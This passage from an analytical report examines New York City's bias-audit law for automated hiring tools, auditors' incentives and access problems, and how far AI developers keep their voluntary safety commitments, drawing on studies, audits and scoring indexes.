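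#### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

In 83 percent of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several audits it was missing for well over half of them. Many people decline to give this information, and the department forbids auditors to guess it from names or other clues.

Gerchick's team calculated how much this could matter. They took each group in turn and supposed that everyone with missing information belonged to it. If *s* members of the group were selected out of *a* who applied, and *x* people have missing information, the group's true selection rate must lie between

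s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

The lower figure assumes that the tool rejected all the unknown people, and the upper figure assumes that it selected them all. Dividing each figure by the selection rate of the most-selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

An example in the city's rule shows how widely the ratio can vary when demographic data is missing. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 44 percent, and 52 percent of white applicants, so the ratio of the two rates is 0.84. The sex or race of another 250 people is unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would fall to 170 out of 640, or 27 percent, and the ratio to 0.51. If all 250 were Black and the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

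Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that neither extreme is likely. Under the extreme assumption, 70 percent of the impact ratios they could test might be below 0.8. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent. The second figure is more useful, though it is still based on the worst case for each group, and people who withhold their race may differ from those who give it. Employers could narrow the range by publishing the selection rate for the unknown applicants, which they can already calculate from their records.

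Some companies still made strong claims about their audits. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the published version of the audit apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, including some that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick's team found no published audit in which that auditor had reported a failure.

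### Low ratios in public, and perhaps lower ones in private

The two studies seem to disagree about how often tools do badly. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 measured impact ratios, or 2.3 percent, were below 0.8. (They also report that 96 percent were above 0.8, which doesn't quite match that count.) Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits.

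Most of the disagreement may come from what the studies counted. Wright's 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If 2.3 percent of ratios were low and they were scattered at random, about half of reports with 30 ratios would contain at least one. Both figures can therefore be right, although this calculation doesn't prove that the studies agree, because low ratios probably cluster in certain tools and the samples differ.

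A low ratio also doesn't prove discrimination, since groups can differ in qualifications and a small group may fall below 0.8 by chance. All the low ratios that Gerchick's team found came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. In 41 percent of the sets of results with a low ratio, applicants from a non-white group were selected at less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The rest followed no clear pattern.

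Employers decide whether to publish an audit, and they have a reason to withhold a bad one. If an employer publishes a ratio below 0.8, a rejected applicant's lawyer or the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, could use it as evidence against the employer. A discrimination case can cost far more than the city's penalties, so the employer's lawyer may well advise withholding the audit and risking the fine.

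Wright and colleagues report that several auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Interviewees also thought that many, if not most, of the tools on the market had impact ratios below 0.8 for some group. They may remember the bad tools best, but they had seen unpublished results. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with low ratios in two demographic areas. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it didn't reply when they asked.

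### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting Group, gives a fuller account. DCI conducts bias audits under the law, so it stands to gain if employers fear stricter enforcement.

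The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. These violations are unproven, and one company may account for several, but the difference is too large for strictness alone to explain. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews but did not use it, and it did not consult the city's technology office, though it could have.

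All 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. The department was therefore checking companies that had made at least some effort to comply, and it still missed most of the potential problems. The comparison did not include employers that had published no audit.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tried to file complaints by calling 311, the city's general helpline, but 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants would struggle to complain about a tool the employer hadn't disclosed, even if the helpline worked perfectly.

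Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the consequence gap resulted partly from officials' choices as well as from a defect in the law. The department blamed limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is a weak defence because it had done little to look for any.

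The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it might review some. These were arguably the most important recommendations, because handling complaints better achieves little when few people complain.

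Since then, the department has gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who formerly headed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and took over in early 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has also given it more money, staff and technical expertise. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warns companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and advises them to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an account of an October 2026 City Council hearing, describes Levine's AI strategy as emphasising enforcement of existing laws. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. These sources do not establish that the department has revisited the 17 potential violations the Comptroller identified.

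### Whether publication helps without a pass mark

There is a reasonable case for requiring employers to publish results even if no result counts as a failure. Wright and colleagues criticize the law but think its most likely benefit is that it forces employers to stop, measure what their tools do, and discuss whether they need them. The company that stopped using its tools in New York may be an example. The law has also created a market for auditors, given researchers data they could not otherwise have had, and made it possible to discover that some auditors were testing random numbers.

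A pass mark would have drawbacks too. Vendors might reach 0.8 by making their tools less accurate, and a tool with a ratio of 0.81 would look safe when it might not be. But publication can change employers' behaviour only if somebody reads the results and can act on them, and the law relies on job applicants for much of that.

The students' experience suggests that few applicants will find an employer's notice or audit. The students often failed to find one within 30 minutes, after clicking through an average of 17 pages for notices and 19 for audits. Employers put the documents in website footers, FAQs and drop-down menus, among privacy policies and diversity statements. Only 31 percent of the documents that students thought might be audit reports actually were. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool.

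An applicant who does find an audit will probably not learn much from it. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the 13 different reports they examined explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The applicant also can't compare the software with human recruiters, who may be more biased, because employers don't have to publish selection rates for them. Employers can refuse to offer another process, so an applicant who dislikes the numbers may have to look for a different job.

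The case for publishing audits is therefore much stronger for expert readers than for applicants. Journalists, researchers and regulators can compare hundreds of ratios and spot a suspicious pattern, but only if they can find the audits. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register each audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency keep all past and current audits on one public website. This would cost little and would not require agreement on a threshold. Registration would not expose employers that wrongly decide they are exempt, so Wright and colleagues would also make coverage depend on what a tool does, regardless of how much weight an employer claims to give it.

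### How far one city's experience generalises

Some of the law's problems are specific to New York or the United States. A city has little power over vendors based elsewhere, so New York put the duties on employers, who often can't see the vendor's data or code. The fear that a published ratio will be used in court depends on American discrimination law. Most of the evidence also comes from the first 16 months of enforcement, when auditors and employers were still learning.

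An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect from January 2026, requires notice when employers use AI and prohibits discriminatory uses of it in employment decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An Illinois employer can't satisfy that ban by publishing an unfavorable audit result. But someone still has to detect the discrimination, and a ban alone gives applicants fewer statistics to start from than New York's audits do.

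The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It avoids two of New York's difficulties. The European Commission designates the companies by name, so a platform can't decide for itself that it is exempt. The auditor must also conclude whether the company complied, and the conclusion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. A company that gets anything less than a positive report has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. But as in New York, the audited company pays for the audit.

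Designating companies by name is practical for a few dozen online services, but not for every employer in New York. Officials would have a much shorter list if they regulated vendors instead, since only 22 vendors supplied the tools in Gerchick's 116 audits. Reaching vendors outside the city would take a state or federal law, and a vendor's audit would still not cover what each employer does with the scores, such as interviewing only the top 20.

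## What auditors and compliance staff report

New York's published audits include the auditors' figures but don't show what the employer asked for, which data it held back or what it did with the auditor's advice. Several researchers have tried to find out by asking the people who do the audits.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 2022) surveys the auditing field as a whole. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024) draws on interviews with auditors who mostly serve private companies. The participants in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) also included journalists, campaigners and officials. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with industry staff, and Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos held their workshop with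 developers at a start-up.

| Study | Who took part | Method | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costanza-Chock and colleagues | 152 people, of whom 56 had worked on an audit, and 10 leading figures | Survey and interviews | Auditors rarely use a common method or publish results, and most can't get companies to commit to fixing problems |
| Schiff and colleagues | 34 people from 23 organisations in seven countries | Interviews, April to August 2022 | Audits follow the stages of a financial audit, but cover few topics and seldom reach the public |
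| Ojewale and colleagues | 35 people who audit AI or build tools for it | 27 interviews and a catalogue of 390 tools | Auditors have many tools for evaluating systems and few for getting anyone to act on the results |
| McCormack and colleagues | 15 industry staff in Ireland and the UK | One-hour interviews | Compliance depends heavily on good faith, and staff have financial reasons to pass |
| Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos | 8 staff at one certified start-up | A 90-minute workshop in November 2025, with surveys before and after | Developers engage with a duty if they can see what it does for users or for their own work |

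The participants in these studies chose to take part and may not be typical. Two-thirds of the 100 auditors Schiff and colleagues contacted did not give an interview. Ojewale's and McCormack's teams recruited through their own networks, and 90 of Costanza-Chock's 152 respondents were in the United States. The same well-connected auditors may appear in more than one study, so the agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it seems.

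Interviewees also have a stake in what they say. Auditors earn more if the law requires audits, and they may prefer to blame their clients when an audit achieves nothing. All three studies of auditors collected their data before the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. The auditors' accounts are good evidence of how an audit can go wrong, but not of how often that happens.

### Why auditors keep returning to bias, privacy and explainability

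Before an audit starts, the company and the auditor agree on what it will cover. Schiff and colleagues found that companies and auditors mostly settled on bias, privacy and explainability (how well people can understand why a model gave a particular output). One reason was that clients wanted the checks they expected regulators to require.

Another reason is that methods already exist for these topics. Ojewale and colleagues found 116 tools for analysing how a model performs, mostly by measuring its accuracy, explainability or fairness. Only two tools were specifically for qualitative analysis. An auditor with a few weeks and a fixed fee can run a fairness test and chart the results in about a day. Finding out whether recruiters question a score takes much longer, and the result is harder to defend to a sceptical client.

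The auditors surveyed by Costanza-Chock and colleagues showed the same preference. About 78 percent tested accuracy, fairness or statistical soundness on sample data, but only about half checked whether people could report harm or appeal a decision, and fewer than 40 percent looked at whistleblower protection.

Methods that are easy to use are not always good. One start-up auditor who spoke to Ojewale and colleagues was not convinced that some popular methods were valid. The most popular performance tool the team found on the code-sharing site GitHub was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. Critics have argued that its scores are easy to misuse and may be unsuitable for deciding whether a procedure was just.

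An internal auditor in Canada told Schiff and colleagues that he had started with a simple plan to define fairness, measure it, and sort systems into fair and unfair ones, but gave it up after doing some reading. When better fairness scores meant worse performance, the auditors in that study left the choice of threshold to whoever had requested the audit. A senior data analyst described to McCormack and colleagues how this can work in finance and insurance. Staff show senior leaders several versions of a model, and the leaders choose mainly by profit.

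### Unclear rules and missing records

Clients often ask auditors what the law requires. One auditor told Schiff and colleagues that the answer was basically "I don't know, regulators don't know". Auditors then have to decide for themselves which standards matter and what vague phrases mean, so two auditors could examine the same hiring tool and reach different verdicts without either making a mistake.

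In Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey, only 7 percent of auditors used a standard framework and set of tools. Schiff and colleagues see progress in the dozens of laws, standards and frameworks their interviewees mentioned. They may be right, but a longer list also gives auditors more to disagree about.

The AI Act has not ended the confusion. Five of McCormack's 15 interviewees were unsure what it would mean in practice. At the start-up that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied, a participant complained that the requirements "could mean everything and nothing", even though Jarvers had simplified the legal text. The company uses other firms' models and doesn't train its own, so its developers struggled to see what the data governance rules required of them. The Act also provides for a simplified technical documentation form for small firms, but some 18 months after the Act became law,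 the form did not exist, and the company couldn't tell whether to write the full version or wait.

Even a clear rule is hard to check without records. The auditors in Schiff's study described clients who could not locate their own data or the people who had made the trade-offs in a model, and the auditors spent much of their time persuading companies to start keeping records. A government auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that 90 percent of the work was figuring out what a dataset's tables and columns meant and how they fit together. Verma and colleagues partly blame the pace of the industry, in which developers work on several projects at once and see documentation as optional.

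Some gaps in the records may be deliberate. Several people Costanza-Chock and colleagues interviewed said companies avoided audits for fear of legal liability. If a company never measures how its software treats women, its lawyers can say it didn't know. The head of internal audit at a social media company described the same reasoning, that if the company looked, it would find a problem and then have to fix it.

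Auditors' access depends a good deal on who they work for. In the survey, 58 percent of outside auditors under contract and half of those without one lacked access to data or technical details, while none of the internal auditors did. The two outside groups had at most 16 and 11 people, so the difference between them is not meaningful. Auditors without a contract often collect their own data, for example by copying it from websites or asking volunteers to share what they see. This can breach a site's terms of service, and in 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising in this way.

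A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that inside access "can actually be a trap", because a company controls what its guests see, whereas a system's outputs are what affect people. This argument is good when auditors want to find out whether a platform shows different job advertisements to men and women, but much weaker when they want to find out whether managers knew about it, since that answer is in emails and test reports.

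### Whom auditors consult and who reads their reports

Auditors talk mainly to data scientists, engineers, executives and legal or risk staff. Few of the auditors Schiff and colleagues interviewed had sought out members of the public. In Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey, 19 of 46 auditors called it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two linked to documents showing that they had done so. Others may have involved them but been unable to share the documents.

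Consulting people also doesn't guarantee that anything will change. The social media company's head of internal audit had seen plenty of workshops with sticky notes, and perhaps a couple of product tweaks afterwards, but had never seen the results lead to changes in the model, the code or the data.

Very few reports become public. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven linked to some documentation and four to results. Several explained that they had signed confidentiality agreements. The auditors in Schiff's study wrote almost entirely for readers inside the company, and auditors interviewed about New York's law knew of clients who paid for an audit and then withheld it. Yet 82 percent of the survey's respondents thought the law should require at least some disclosure.

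A private report could still work if the company acted on it. But 28 of 43 auditors told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that they needed a commitment from companies to fix problems within a set time and did not get one. The same study found that 80 percent of auditors had at least once recommended changes that a company did not make. That figure doesn't measure how much advice companies ignored, and some of the advice may have been bad. Many of the auditors in Schiff's study had no measure of whether an audit had succeeded, and some had never thought about the question.

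### When the audited company chooses and pays the auditor

Most commercial auditors depend on the companies they examine. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites clear precedents in other fields where auditors' judgement suffered because the audited company selected, paid or employed them.

Suppose an auditor charges a company €50,000 a year and expects four more years of work if the company passes. A bad report that ended the relationship would cost the auditor €200,000. If the chance of anyone discovering that the auditor was too lenient is 5 percent, discovery would have to cost the auditor more than €4 million for leniency to lose money on average. Real auditors care about more than money, and some clients stay after a bad report. But confidentiality keeps the chance of discovery low, which strengthens the incentive to be lenient.

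McCormack and colleagues' interviewees said that employees' bonuses could depend on the company obtaining a certificate, which rewarded them for doing the minimum or even lying. They also said that external auditors sometimes discussed their findings with the company before writing anything official. These conversations can be a harmless way to correct factual errors, but they also let the two sides settle a problem without recording it.

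This evidence is weak. Only two of the 15 interviewees mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off, and their example was ISO 27001, an information security standard. None of the 15 worked as an auditor. However, the incentive itself is clear from the contract.

Many AI auditors also sell advice. Schiff and colleagues found that outside auditors hoped for continuing work as both auditors and consultants, and that clients had asked several to build models that performed better or were less biased. An auditor who has rebuilt a client's hiring model is a poor choice to audit it the following year. Many of the interviewees doubted that they were doing "true" auditing. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes further pressure from investors, in a market driven by traditional audit firms, standardisation, share prices and venture capital.

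Auditors can also gain useful access when the company they audit pays them. The hiring company pymetrics paid university researchers to audit its software. They examined its code, tested it on deliberately biased data and published the results, which an outsider could hardly have done. Other academics objected when pymetrics promoted the study as a third-party audit, because the company had funded the work and several of its employees were co-authors. The study was more informative than most independent audits, but the objection was fair because readers needed to know who had paid for it.

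### Rituals of verification

The accounting scholar Michael Power offered a more general explanation in his 1997 book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*. Audits had spread through British public life, and Power argued that they often examined an organisation's systems of control instead of its work. They reassured people that somebody was in charge, whether or not the work improved. Organisations also changed to suit the auditor. Verma and colleagues quote Power's description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable".

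A hospital that uses AI to read scans might start a monthly meeting on AI risks because an auditor will want to see minutes. The minutes may be honest enough to satisfy the auditor, and the meeting may even be useful, but the auditor can learn very little from the minutes about how carefully doctors check the software on a night shift.

Sociologists call this pattern decoupling. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly because outsiders expect them to. If those structures interfere with daily work, the organisation keeps them but lets the work diverge from them.

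The start-up in Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos' study is a small example of decoupling. It held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, yet before the workshop its AI governance existed mainly in Jarvers's head and in documents that colleagues rarely used. One task from the workshop was to tell the development team about the company's existing risk management system. The developers did deal with risks, but informally, as they debugged and reviewed code. Decoupled work isn't always worse than the paperwork describes, but an auditor who reads only the paperwork won't see how the work is done.

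Compliance and product work can also overlap. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events, and the developers already wanted better logs to trace errors reported by customers, so they installed one tool for both purposes. But they thought technical documentation had "negligible" benefits beyond compliance, and they rated formal risk management as a lot of effort for little gain. After the workshop, seven of the eight still agreed that governance competed with product improvements for time and money. The study followed the company for only eight weeks afterwards, which was too short to tell whether the new habits lasted.

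Power's thesis is hard to test with interviews, because people who take part in a ritual may sincerely believe it works, and critics can dismiss almost any improvement as cosmetic. A fair test would compare the systems of audited and unaudited companies over time, which none of these studies did.

### What internal and paid audits can still change

Some audits do more than reassure people. In 2018 news broke that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after its own staff found that it discriminated against women. One auditor told Schiff and colleagues that removing 20 features from a client's model and adjusting its settings had greatly reduced its disparate impact. Other auditors had persuaded clients to list their models for the first time. Internal auditors can also catch a problem before release, when it is cheapest to fix. But Verma and colleagues note that outsiders rarely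 see the results and so have little reason to trust them.

*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) gives the most detailed account of a paid audit. Mökander and Floridi spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca, sitting in on meetings, reading working documents and interviewing 18 people. The company had published ethical principles for data and AI in November 2020, and a professional services firm audited it against those principles in late 2021.

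Much of the difficulty came from ordinary management problems. Staff could not agree on what counted as AI, and one manager insisted that their team did only standard statistics. AstraZeneca dealt with this by listing examples of what the rules covered, such as an automated test that sorted patients into different arms of a clinical trial, and what they did not, such as a simple statistical test during data analysis. The company took about six months to write the principles and another year to spread them, and some employees had still not heard of the compliance document when the auditors arrived.

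The auditors asked how AstraZeneca had collected and cleaned its training data. For systems it had bought, neither the company nor the auditors could see everything the supplier had done. When the auditors asked about the data behind one system, an employee replied, "I don't know to be honest." That answer was a useful finding, and managers also received useful feedback on how they governed AI.

The AstraZeneca study is better evidence that an audit can expose problems than that it fixes them. The auditing firm reviewed processes and selected projects but did not technically test any AI system. AstraZeneca had no complete list of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the company to help pick the projects. AstraZeneca had also introduced a rulebook, a review board and an internal advice service, and the study can't separate their effects from the audit's. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's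 doctoral studentship, though the university administered the money.

AstraZeneca also wrote the principles used as criteria in its audit. Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, warn about this practice in a report covered in Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by ‘audit-washing’ practices*. They argue that judging companies by their own goals makes "audit-washing" easier, meaning the use of a weak audit to make a company look responsible. AstraZeneca's audit was mainly for its own managers, so the criticism doesn't really apply, but it would if the company advertised the audit as proof that its AI was safe.

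### Accreditation and an audit standards board

Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend a formal way to evaluate auditors, and possibly to accredit them. But their respondents ranked accreditation among the bottom three of 13 possible reforms, and ranked a law requiring audits first. Most respondents were not auditors, so the low ranking may not simply reflect auditors' resistance to being scrutinized.

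Accreditation would help clients and regulators avoid incompetent auditors. ISO/IEC 42006 already sets competence rules for certifiers of AI management systems. But accreditation does little about the conflict of interest that arises when clients pay their auditors, because an accredited auditor still wants to keep the client. It could also do harm if lawmakers let only accredited auditors examine systems, because this could exclude the journalists and campaigners who have carried out some of the most influential audits. It is also difficult to test whether someone audits well, because the field has not agreed on what a good audit is.

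In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that fixed standards become outdated too quickly and that a permanent body should keep audit methods current. Within about a year, for example, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to process and generate images, so an audit designed for the first version would have missed many of the later version's abilities. They also want auditors to examine how a company develops AI and how seriously its staff take safety, because some faults, such as tampered training data, may not be detectable in the finished model.

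Manheim and colleagues argue for an AI audit standards board by comparison with finance, aviation, nuclear power and medicines, where independent bodies set or oversee standards. The comparison makes the proposal plausible, but nobody has tried such a board for AI. They go too far in calling the creation of audit standards "actively harmful", because even an outdated standard gives an auditor grounds to fail a company that can't meet it. A board would also have to publish standards of its own. Companies might gain influence over it, a danger they acknowledge, citing the regulation of medicines.

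A board would be much more useful if it also inspected auditors. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, does both for the auditors of listed companies. In the earlier example, suppose inspectors raised the chance of discovering a lenient audit from 5 to 50 percent. A penalty of €400,000, rather than €4 million, would then be enough to make leniency unprofitable on average. The board would need access to confidential reports and the power to punish auditors, which would probably require a law.

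An experiment outside AI supports changing auditors' incentives. In 2013 Esther Duflo and colleagues published a two-year study of pollution audits at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the study does not show how much each change mattered.

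An AI board could copy all of this for some checks. If a company keeps its data, a second auditor can recalculate an impact ratio, much as a technician can return to a chimney and measure the smoke again. A finding that human oversight is "effective" would be harder to recheck, because a second auditor who disagreed might have interpreted the word differently.

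## Whether AI companies keep their published commitments

Since 2023, the leading AI developers have made many safety promises, mostly to governments and mostly with no penalty for breaking them. Outside researchers can rarely see inside these companies, so they compare each company's promises with what it has published.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on these commitments.

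The commitments did not define what would count as keeping them. Wang and colleagues therefore split them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point if its own public documents showed that the answer was yes. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, and stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of 30 points, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed only in July 2024, so it had about five months to publish anything.

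| Commitment | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting on what models can do and their risks | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming, or attacking one's own model to find flaws | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
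| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Wang and colleagues give two different average scores for weight security. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data analysis company, which scores zero in the text and full marks in the results table.

Companies scored highest on watermarking, but many got full marks only because they don't make models that produce sound or images. The eight that do averaged 84 percent, which is still the highest for any commitment.

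Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers. This is only moderately good, since they would have agreed on about half if each had answered yes or no at random with equal odds. They attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments, because it is hard to say, for example, when a company has done enough to "protect children". Meta got that point for working with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

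### What a score of zero means

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that protects its weights well but discloses nothing about it therefore scores zero, the same as one that leaves them on an unprotected server. The 17 percent is best read as a minimum, and even that assumes the companies that described their security told the truth. New York's missing bias audits raise the same problem.

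Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that companies may have good reasons to keep security measures secret. But they think it is fair to judge companies on disclosure because the promises were so public. They add that for each of the three questions on weight security, at least one company passed, so the others could probably reveal more without helping thieves. They published the reasons and sources for every score, so companies can point out any mistakes in the scoring.

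Several companies have published accounts of how they kept the commitments, and Wang and colleagues dispute some of them. Meta counted its public releases about its models as information sharing, while the researchers wanted evidence that it had shared something beyond what it made public. That dispute is about what the promise meant, so more disclosure would not settle it. Salesforce cited its rewards for finding security flaws but did not specify that they covered its AI systems. Anthropic has a web page that matches each of its commitments to the steps it has taken, which is useful to a sceptical reader even though Anthropic wrote it.

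The scores also don't show whether the promises changed what the companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent, but the first group may already have been doing more of what they promised. All 16 companies reported on what their models could do, which they had strong commercial reasons to do anyway.

### The 2024 promises in Seoul

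At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, which explain how a company will identify and address severe risks from its models. Others joined later. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original signers had not fully kept the promise by the February 2025 deadline.

Some commitments are easy to keep. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, as reproduced by ETO AGORA, companies promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess whether they follow their frameworks, so a company could keep this promise by stating that no outsiders are involved.

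*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit.

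Comparing a young industry with aviation may be unfair, so Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks on each criterion. It would score 54 percent, three times the median. This is a fairer standard, although one company might not be able to adopt all the good practices found across the 12.

These scores measure what companies have promised, not whether they keep their promises, so a company that scores 34 percent could follow its framework more closely than one that scores 54 percent. Stelling and colleagues found that many of the promises would be hard to check, because most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that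 outsiders have done little to assess whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest scoring project is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff used public documents and a company survey to collect evidence on nine companies under 37 headings. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, judging for themselves which evidence mattered most. Each company's overall grade is an average of its six area grades.

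| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Signed, framework published | Signed |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Signed, framework published | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Signed, framework published | Signed |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Signed, framework published | Declined |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Signed, no framework published | No public position |
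| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | Not signed | No public position |
| xAI | F | D | Signed, framework published | Signed one chapter |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Not signed | No public position |
| Mistral | F | F | Signed, no framework published | Signed |

Signing seems to be a poor guide to a company's grade, since Mistral signed both documents and came last. Mistral may still have an unpublished framework, because the EU code has companies send theirs to the Commission's AI Office, but Mistral promised in Seoul to publish one.

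The Future of Life Institute used the survey to seek information missing from public documents, such as whether a company had financial ties to the outsiders who tested its models. Five of the nine companies replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had replied for every earlier edition. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

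The index's 37 headings include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could have good safety practices and still disagree with that statement. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether a company got a C because all the experts thought it mediocre or because half of them wanted to fail it and the rest graded it higher.

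Anthropic scored 80 percent on the White House commitments, 34 percent on its framework and a C+ in the index. It came first or second each time, so the three projects agree much more on which company is ahead than on how well the leader is doing. The score depends mostly on the standard used, and a headline that quotes only one score could make the company look either careful or reckless.

### Promises that change

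A company can avoid breaking a commitment by changing it first. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a risk threshold. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it moved the decision to consider a pause into industry-wide recommendations in the third version of its framework. It explicitly does not commit to following those recommendations alone. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

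A serious argument for such changes is that if one careful company stops while its rivals carry on, less careful companies may build the most powerful models. But that was just as true when the companies made the pledges, and a promise that lasts only until it becomes hard to keep gives the public very little assurance. Frameworks do need revising as companies learn more, but Stelling and colleagues note that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision improves a framework or weakens it.

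### When a promise becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice now attach legal consequences to some of these promises. The two state laws apply their main duties to large developers of the most advanced models. The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
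| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027, as signed | AI Act duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| What companies publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce the risks |
| Who checks | The attorney general can sue, and the state's emergency office receives incident reports | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general | The Commission's AI Office, which receives the full documents |
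| Is outside assessment required? | No, but companies must disclose how far they used it | No | Usually, for models with systemic risk |
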